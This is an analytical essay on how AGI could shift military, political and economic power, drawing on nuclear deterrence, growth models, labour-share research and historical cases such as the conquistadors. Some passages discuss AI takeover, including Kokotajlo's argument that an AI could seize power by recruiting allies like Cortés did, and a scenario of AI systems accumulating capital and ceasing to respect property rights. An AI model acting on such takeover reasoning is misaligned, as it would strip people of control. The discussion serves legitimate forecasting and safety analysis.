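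AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists similar requirements but treats the danger as more serious. The attacker would have to find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers at the same time, and prevent the rival from launching as soon as it detected the attack. According to pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, AI-assisted research could make it practical to locate these weapons, target them more precisely, and shoot down whatever survived.

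A first strike does not have to be as close to perfect if the attacker can also defend against retaliation. If a rival had 1,000 warheads, a strike that destroyed 95 percent would leave 50, and a defence that stopped 90 percent of those would let five through. Five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe that few leaders would accept, but the difficulty of a perfect strike is not enough to conclude that the rival could deter an attack.

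Rivals would respond while this happened. They could use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably, disconnect control systems from outside networks, or find ways to deliver weapons that missile defences could not stop. Fearon thinks even a state without AGI would have many such options. These measures would generally be easier than mounting an attack that had to defeat all of them, although a very fast transition could leave too little time to adopt them.

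AGI could also make nuclear war more likely without ever making a successful first strike possible, because leaders might wrongly believe that deterrence was about to fail. A policy brief from APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, warns that fear of AI exposing submarines and mobile missiles could itself trigger a crisis. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack before that happened.

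### A government with a one-year lead

Suppose that the United States government is subject to its normal checks, controls the best AI with a one-year lead over China, and has an army and police that still consist mostly of people. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of US models would be about 10 times that of Chinese models.

The government's lead over its own citizens depends on how long it takes Congress, the courts, the states and the opposition party to get comparable AI. They might have it immediately if the government shared its models, or not for many years if it kept them secret, so a one-year lead over China is a poor guide to the government's lead at home. A Chinese company could also shorten the domestic gap by publishing an open-weight model that Americans could download.

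During the first months, the government would gain power mostly in administration and persuasion. It could check tax returns, draft regulations and tailor its messages to particular voters with far fewer staff, so civil servants would lose some of their ability to delay or refuse. Congress could still withhold money, judges could still block orders, and the states would still run their own police forces. A president who wanted to ignore all of them would need human soldiers to obey, because a year is a short time to build and deploy a robot army.

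The country would probably remain a democracy with a stronger presidency. If the president obtains AI that obeys no one else and denies it to Congress, a separate projection is needed, because one leader would then be in control. If the army is already largely automated when the lead begins, that leader might not need soldiers.

The government could quickly use its lead abroad for intelligence and hacking. It might disable the defences of a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally, and win a war with fewer losses. Allies would have good reason to stay close in return for access to American AI. The government might gain an advantage in a dispute with China over territory that mattered little to either side, but it could not safely invade China. If American AI designed a new weapon in the sixth month, China might match that AI before the weapon entered service.

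After a year, the United States would have more influence over weaker countries but no decisive strategic advantage over China. It would keep some of its gains after the lead ended, such as stolen secrets, new alliances and any weapons it had finished building.

With a doubling time of two weeks, the capability ratio would be about 67 million. The analyst would still have to judge whether AI could design and build automated factories within the year and whether it could find China's submarines. The government might dominate abroad and stop needing its soldiers at home if AI could do both. If it could do neither, much of the technical lead would be unusable before China caught up.

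### What would decide between the two views

Within a country, the two sides disagree most about whether people who can still refuse to cooperate will keep their leverage. One could choose a specific act, such as arresting the members of a legislature, and count how many people would have to cooperate for it to succeed. The case for concentration would be much stronger if that number fell from thousands to a handful as armies and police forces adopted AI, while the opposing case would be stronger if it stayed high because machines still needed people to operate, supply and repair them, or because armies insisted on human approval. Counting robots or AI contracts would not be enough, since one indispensable group of people can stop a highly automated force.

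One could test gradual disempowerment by tracking established democracies as AI companies provided a growing share of their revenue. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that governments would become less responsive to voters, even if elections continued. Selectorate theory implies that governments would keep spending on the public as long as leaders needed a large coalition to win. Cases where voters wanted something that AI companies opposed would be especially informative. Companies often defeat voters now, so a single defeat would prove little, but a lasting decline in how often voters got their way would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

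Internationally, the most important question is whether finding and destroying nuclear weapons becomes easier faster than hiding and protecting them. Repeated success in tracking every submarine on patrol would be strong evidence against Fearon's view, while cheap decoys that still fooled the best AI would support it. Governments would probably keep such results secret, so outsiders might have to rely on what nuclear states did with their own forces, such as dispersing missiles or building new kinds of delivery systems, though those changes would show only that the states were afraid.

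## Projecting economic power

A sudden technological change can shift economic power between countries and, within each country, between people who own machines and people who work for wages. An analyst has to project these two shifts separately because they can go in opposite directions. For example, if a country produces 25 percent of the world's output and 60 percent of its income goes to workers, those workers receive 15 percent of world output. If AI doubled the country's share of world output to 50 percent but cut the workers' share of its income to 20 percent, they would receive only 10 percent of world output.

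### How one country could outgrow the rest

Most accounts of a decisive strategic advantage involve weapons or hacking. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers a peaceful route. The country that led in AI might keep growing until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

Ordinary growth does not have this effect. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large after both have doubled.

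Davidson argues that growth could keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend on chips and robots. Most economists, he notes, don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. He illustrates the idea with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. At any moment the economy's yearly growth rate is k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the gap widens as follows:

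| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy grows at 2 percent a year at the start and at 100 percent a year by year 49, while the smaller one never grows much faster than 2 percent. The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so the formula can only describe a period before some physical limit slows growth. Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few years. If growth hit a limit in year 40, the larger economy would be six times the size of the smaller one, which is a big advantage but far from dominance.

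### Trade, suppliers, copying and precedent

The formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, it would face a bloc three times its size, and by the same formula the bloc would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs to produce more than half of world output before it stops trading. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70 percent. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half.

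However, no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to work out ASML's methods for itself. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. Because it could survive without trade, it could also insist on terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

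This reply assumes that the damage is roughly equal. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level and everyone else's fell to half, the leader's share would drop from 60 percent to 50, and the leader would lose the majority it needs.

Davidson finds the objection about copying more convincing. Japan and China at times grew much faster than the United States, partly because adopting a technology is easier than inventing one. AI also spreads this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Foreign customers can take a robot apart or train their own models on the answers of an AI system they pay to use. To prevent this, a government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales, which would make the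 country poorer but hold others back even more.

Trade would also move production abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build robots. If those robots then built more robots, much of the growth would happen in Germany.

The remaining objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of output, a group of 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, but 26 of the winners could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a group of countries together, and that the risk is smaller for a single country because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.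 The problem still seems serious for a coalition with a narrow majority. If it had 55 percent of world output and a member with 10 percent left, the remaining members would have only 45 percent.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. The United States and its allies might do so against authoritarian rivals by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also do it, using obedient AI systems to control the economy and forbid sales that would spread the technology.

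It therefore matters who controls the technology. A democracy with many competing companies would be bad at keeping its technology to itself, while a dictator or a single dominant company would be better at it. Davidson sets military responses aside, so his conclusion doesn't account for what rivals with nuclear weapons might do as they fell behind.

### When copying is too slow

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that ordinary copying would be too slow to matter. People leak secrets, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed, and would still do so at that speed after the leader's research accelerated. If engineers need a year to copy a new product while the leader progresses at 100 times the normal pace, the leader will have made a century's worth of progress by the time they finish. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research, because no human employee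 would know the important secrets.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence whose rivals had nothing comparable. If the rivals' AI were six months behind, they could copy faster than people can now, but still much more slowly than the leader could invent, and their copies would probably be obsolete by the time they were finished.

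Davidson accepted that a six-month lead in the middle of an intelligence explosion could be too large for followers to close by copying. But he thought improvements in AI software might level off during the years the leader spent building factories, and followers could use that time to catch up. He also expected companies such as ASML to have a strong bargaining position, because they could wait a few months and work with the runner-up instead.

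The two mainly disagree about whether the leader could build up enough industry before its rivals had similar AI. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and equipment. If the company acquired $1 trillion of this kind of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubled only once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

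Davidson originally thought the company was unlikely to succeed. He later raised his estimate of its chances, because a company that had been through an intelligence explosion would have much more capable AI than one that had only just reached AGI. He still thinks it would need a monopoly on the best AI and no government intervention.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. It is much less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 60 percent of the new resources, since its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it.

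### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

Diffusion could prevent one country from dominating but do little for poor countries. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) observe that for about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. If machines replace workers, this source of growth disappears, and a country's income per person depends mostly on how much capital it already has.

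A poor country might then know how to build a robot factory but be unable to pay for one. Countries with oil or useful minerals could do better, as the Gulf states have in attracting data centres. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so Trammell and Patel expect that even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would not rise above that level for a long time.

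The same delay also produces a larger income gap when growth is fast. Suppose a country always reaches the leader's level of income ten years late. The leader is about 1.2 times as rich as the follower if it grows at 2 percent a year, and about 6.2 times as rich if it grows at 20 percent. A projection should therefore record how long each country takes to put a technology to work, as well as whether it can get the technology at all.

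### Whether machines replace workers

Labour's share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive property. In developed countries capital's share has usually been between 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel explain that it has not kept rising as the rich accumulated more capital because capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, each one earns its owner less and the people who can use them earn more. If robots could swing the hammers, extra capital would stay useful, and its owners' share of income could approach 100 percent.

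Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total wages would still rise by about two thirds. Workers could buy more than before and yet have very little economic power compared with owners.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a model to show that wages can also fall outright. The model treats the economy as a large number of small tasks that differ in complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Because the economy needs every kind of task, the tasks that only people can do limit how much it can produce, and people earn a lot for doing them.

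In the simplest version, one unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do. Labour then stays scarce, and wages stay higher than what a unit of capital earns, as long as

share of tasks machines can do < K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. With four units of capital per worker, the limit is 4/5, or 80 percent. If machines can do 85 percent of tasks, there are too many people for the remaining 15 percent. Some of them have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what one unit of capital earns. If the amount of capital later doubles, the limit rises to 8/9, or about 89 percent, and labour becomes scarce again.

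Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If machines can do everything, the race ends and each worker earns the same as one unit of capital. Labour's share of income is then L / (K + L), where L is the number of workers and K is the number of units of capital. This share is 20 percent with four units of capital per worker and 1 percent with 99.

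Their four scenarios differ mainly in how many difficult tasks there are and how quickly machines reach them:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Continues indefinitely but never covers every task | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Covers every task within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Covers every task within 5 years | Collapse |
| Burst of automation | Covers many tasks soon but leaves a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

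In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output grows about 2 percent a year under business as usual and up to ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse before machines can do everything, so workers could be badly off while many jobs still require people. In the burst scenario, an analyst whose projection ended too early would wrongly conclude that workers had lost permanently.

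Korinek and Suh also consider what could change these results. Scarce minerals could hold back growth and make wages fall further. AI that speeds up invention could raise the earnings of both workers and owners. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines are technically able to do every job. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

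*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, presents a more recent model that runs only to 2030. It compares three possible paths without estimating how likely each is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent.

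In this scenario, owners of capital get essentially the whole gain from AI. If output without AI is 100 and labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, total wages are about 59 instead of 60, and owners receive about 73 instead of 40. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction and electrical work, are 34 percent higher.

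Korinek and colleagues trace this result largely to how long it takes to build more capital. While machines are scarce, their owners can charge a lot for them. In the long run, new machines lower those returns and wages rise. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so people always have physical work to move into. With capable robots, the long run could look more like the AGI scenarios of 2024.

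### Who owns the capital

If most income goes to capital, who receives it depends on who owns the capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that without redistribution or shocks such as wars, wealth becomes more and more concentrated. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital raised wages, but would be right about an economy where machines can replace workers.

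Ownership is already very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the public stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which contributes little to an automated economy. Many new AI companies are also private, so ordinary savers cannot easily buy shares in them. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

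In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates their essay's claim that labour's share will fall to zero from its claim that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found the argument easy to lose track of because it mixes questions about technology, such as how easily machines can replace workers, with questions about who really pays a tax and whether countries can coordinate. Separating the two claims is useful for projections because labour's share could fall to zero without making incomes unequal in a country where everyone owned an equal part of the capital.

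### Different winners under the same controller

Suppose one American company controls the most capable AI, output is 100, and only 10 of it goes to wages. The poorer half of the population earns half of the wages but owns 1 percent of the capital, as it does with American stocks. Its income, and the control of the capital, then depend on policy:

| Policy | Income of the poorer half | Who controls the capital |
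|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 5.9 | Private owners |
| 50 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally | 28 | Private owners |
| Public fund owns half the capital and pays equal dividends | 28 | Private owners and the fund |

The calculation assumes that nobody invests less or moves capital abroad in response. The tax and the public fund produce the same incomes, but the tax leaves the owners in charge of the capital and able to lobby against it. The fund gives the government a direct say in what companies do. It also gives the government free revenue, which can encourage repression where a leader needs few supporters. A policy that makes incomes more equal could therefore concentrate political power.

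One way to avoid this is universal basic capital, in which each citizen personally receives a stake in the country's capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare it with several alternatives in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* and consider it one of the most promising because it makes both ownership and income more equal. People must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership could quickly become concentrated again.

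Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI can do all human work, the income from AI software will shrink towards zero as a share of output, because software can spread to all the available hardware. The share going to physical capital, including computers and robots, would rise towards 100 percent. The owners of data centres could therefore have more economic power than the company that made the best AI model. That company might still earn an enormous amount at first, before the shortage of hardware became the main limit, and it might earn more for longer if it had no competitors. Their economic model does not specify how much market power companies have.

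This affects which taxes keep working. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, could reduce inequality for a while, but its revenue would fall relative to output as the income from AI software shrank. Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital and paying the proceeds to everyone as a basic income that grows with capital income. The permits for robots and computing power in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have similar effects and might be harder to evade, because companies would have to buy them before building anything. Consumption taxes could help during the transition, since they discourage investment less than taxes on capital, but they would work badly if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption.

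Taxing capital is difficult because owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100 percent. Today large countries can punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land is easier to tax because it cannot move, but if natural resources earn only 5 percent of income, a tax on them can't raise more than that.

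Competition between suppliers can change who gains from AI, even without a tax. Suppose American AI raises the yearly output of a German factory from 100 to 300 and costs its supplier 10 to run. A monopoly could charge nearly 200 and leave the factory's owners little better off. If several American companies offered equally good AI, they would undercut one another until the price was close to 10, and the factory's owners would keep about 190 of the extra 200. Most of the gain would then go to Germany, even though the United States leads in AI. Davidson expects fierce competition of this kind unless a single company dominates. An analyst should therefore ask how many suppliers a country has before assuming that its lead in AI will make it rich.

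The controller could also be an AI system. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems respect human property but reinvest their own earnings, so that people own a shrinking fraction of all capital. They treat income going to AI systems like income going to foreign owners, since the country's citizens receive neither. Inequality among people might even decrease, because none of them would own the most productive capital anymore. If the AI systems stopped respecting property rights, taxes and dividends would be irrelevant.

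### RAND's simulation to 2045

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two less extreme futures for an advanced economy. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more of them by buying computing power. Each AI worker does as much as one to ten people. Sytsma assumes that Agent World is safe, that its economy adjusts without disruption, and that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. Because many of the numbers are guesses, he ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the most uncertain ones.

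Average growth from 2025 to 2045 was 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average. Compounding the average growth rates over 20 years gives a ratio of about 2.1, and using Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 percent instead gives about 1.7. Tool World's economy ended up larger in about 2 percent of runs. The most important factor was how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could support.

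The simulation cannot show how owners and workers would divide the gains, because Sytsma fixed capital's share of output at 35 percent. The other 65 percent goes to labour, which in Agent World includes AI systems. If AI systems did 90 percent of the work, human workers would receive 6.5 percent of output, and the rest of labour's share would go to the AI's owners.

Sytsma does not model trade or diffusion either, but his growth rates allow a rough comparison with Davidson's argument. Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output enters Agent World in 2025 while everyone else stays in Tool World until 2045. Its share rises to about 41 percent at the average growth rates, about 36 percent at Agent World's median rate, and about 54 percent using the average ratio of 3.6. Only the last passes the halfway mark that Davidson's argument requires, and all three depend on nobody copying the leader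 for 20 years. If the rest of the world entered Agent World in 2035 and then grew at the leader's average rate, the leader's share in 2045 would be about 32 percent.

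## What past technological leads did to power

Several countries and groups have held a large technological lead, and their histories help test arguments about how such leads turn into power. The same questions apply to each case: who controlled the technology, how large the lead was and how long it lasted, what the holder tried to do, what it gained, and what else could explain the result.

### The American nuclear monopoly

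The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the bomb for just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. President Truman kept the decision to use the bomb for himself, and from 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of the weapons.

The United States' early nuclear lead was much smaller in practice than the power of a single bomb suggests. According to figures the government later declassified, the country had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The bombs were stored unassembled, and a team of about 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. In early 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

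In May 1949 a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that carrying out the existing war plan would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent if 133 bombs hit 70 Soviet cities. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

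Truman never adopted such a policy. His advisers considered preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of strategy from April 1950, and rejected it. They thought an attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb by then, so the review is only indirect evidence of why the United States had held back earlier.

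In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs, on conditions. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working.

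The Soviet Union replied to the Baruch Plan five days later with a plan to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what anyone else was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

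Nuclear technology was comparatively easy to cover with such an agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that it has few uses and requires facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets.

After Japan surrendered, the United States made few gains that can be confidently traced to its atomic monopoly. The monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers outlasted the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but Stalin, whose country had lost about 27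 million people in the war, may never have planned one.

Until about 1948, the shortage of bombs is enough to explain why the monopoly did not bring domination. By 1949 the United States had about 170, so its own restraint probably mattered more, but the lead was nearly over, though American officials did not know it. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the American design. A government that expects a long lead has less reason to use it early. A controller who thought like Groves might have acted differently, so the case is better evidence about the limits of the bomb than about what every holder of a monopoly would do.

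### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The United States did not come to dominate the world with the atomic bomb, but a few hundred Spaniards with swords and slow-loading guns brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from such conquests that an AI system might be able to take over the world without godlike technology.

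Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage, was driven out of the city with heavy losses, and came back to conquer it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him for some months, and later through puppet emperors.

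The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, which were new to their opponents but old in Europe. The sudden change was therefore the contact between two societies, not an invention. The Spaniards' technical advantage was limited. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, says that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times.

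Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience conquering unfamiliar peoples and their opponents had never dealt with such invaders. He stresses that he is not a historian.

To see whether Cortés and Pizarro fitted a pattern, he looked for a third case and found Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

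This search started from successful conquerors, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He pointed out that there were no other empires of that size for them to conquer. But if 12 expeditions failed, whatever the reason, and two succeeded, a group setting out from Spain had about a 14 percent chance of success.

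Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox broke out during the war with Cortés and killed huge numbers of local people on both sides but few Spaniards.

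Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books. Afonso's victories support that decision, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in them. However, Afonso wanted to hold ports and control trade, a much smaller aim than ruling an empire.

Population losses alone cannot settle the dispute. An empire that outnumbered its invaders 10,000 to one would still outnumber them 1,000 to one after disease killed 90 percent of its people, which suggests that the invaders had some other advantage. But the empire may lose far more than 90 percent of its ability to fight if it also loses its ruler, his heir and most of its officials, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. It would help to know how well other states defended themselves after losing a similar share of their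 people.

Cortés relied on local allies to conquer Mexico, so the conquest was not the work of 500 men alone. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army. Many of the allies came from cities such as Tlaxcala that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The war was in large part a local uprising that the Spaniards joined, led and later exploited.

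Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were crucial, and he builds his account of takeover around them. He thinks a conqueror mainly has to persuade people to obey, and can start small because each victory brings new allies for the next battle. If he is right, comparing the two sides' initial resources is a poor way to predict the winner. A better way is to ask which groups already resent the existing rulers and what the newcomer could offer them.

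The Spaniards also took much longer to gain control than to win their first victories. They initially left most local power structures in place and collected tribute and labour through them. In Peru, the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

Cortés and Pizarro did not keep the power they had won by conquest, so a projection that ended with either man in control would have been wrong. Cortés had invaded without permission and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. In 1535 the Spanish crown put a viceroy in charge of Mexico, and in 1541 Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro.

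### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution lasted for most of a century, and no single person or organisation controlled it. Thousands of private firms owned the machines. The government tried to keep the technology in Britain by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but these laws often failed. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs, left for the United States in 1789 and soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

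Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and Davidson uses this to suggest that AI could raise the United States' share from 25 percent to about 70. The comparison has to use the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, because a 25 percent share can't grow eightfold. That ratio is now 1 to 3 for the United States. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, or about 73 percent of world output.

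The eightfold figure depends heavily on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and 9 percent in 1870. If the United States made the same gain, it would produce about 52 percent of world output, barely enough for Davidson's argument. Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise only if the starting date is around 1500, long before the first factories. Britain's share of world manufacturing grew much more. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that it rose from about 2 percent in 1750 to 23 percent in 1880, though by 1900 the United States had a larger share.

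Industry helped Britain maintain the world's strongest navy and defeat China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. But it did not let Britain dominate its neighbours, and Britain could not stop Prussia from defeating France and uniting Germany in 1871. Not all of Britain's power came from its factories. The East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before steam power mattered much. Britain also had plentiful coal, and its population more than tripled between 1700 and 1870, which would have raised its output even without new machines.

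### The White House comparison with AI

Historians call the gap that opened between industrialising countries and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could cause a second one. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment and performance, with China second and the European Union third. It gives no figures for Britain's lead during industrialisation, so readers cannot tell how closely the two cases match.

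The Council considers only AI that falls short of AGI, meaning it cannot do everything people can. The estimates it collects of such AI's effect on output range from about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. If the United States gained the full 45 percent and every other country gained nothing, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent. That is a large gain, but proportionally much smaller than Britain's.

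The result is very different if AI can do all human work. The Council cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output could then grow by 45 percent a year. A country that grew this fast while all others did not grow would go from a quarter of world output to half in about three years. Whether AI resembles the Industrial Revolution therefore depends mainly on whether it can do all human work, a possibility the Council leaves out.

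The Council's figures also show that a country's lead in building AI can be larger than its lead in using it. The Council estimates that the United States has 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Americans account for 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent, partly because they lack electricity. If these patterns last, the widest gap may be between the poorest countries and everyone else.

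One of the administration's aims is to establish American dominance by exporting AI technology. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument that a leader has to restrict such exports to outgrow the rest of the world. Exports could still give the United States influence over customers who depend on its chips and models.

### Ding on adoption and invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy more thoroughly than its rivals do. This takes decades, and it depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on having the best scientists. Ding thinks people who study the rise of great powers pay too much attention to who invents things. Their usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating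 a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits while its lead lasts.

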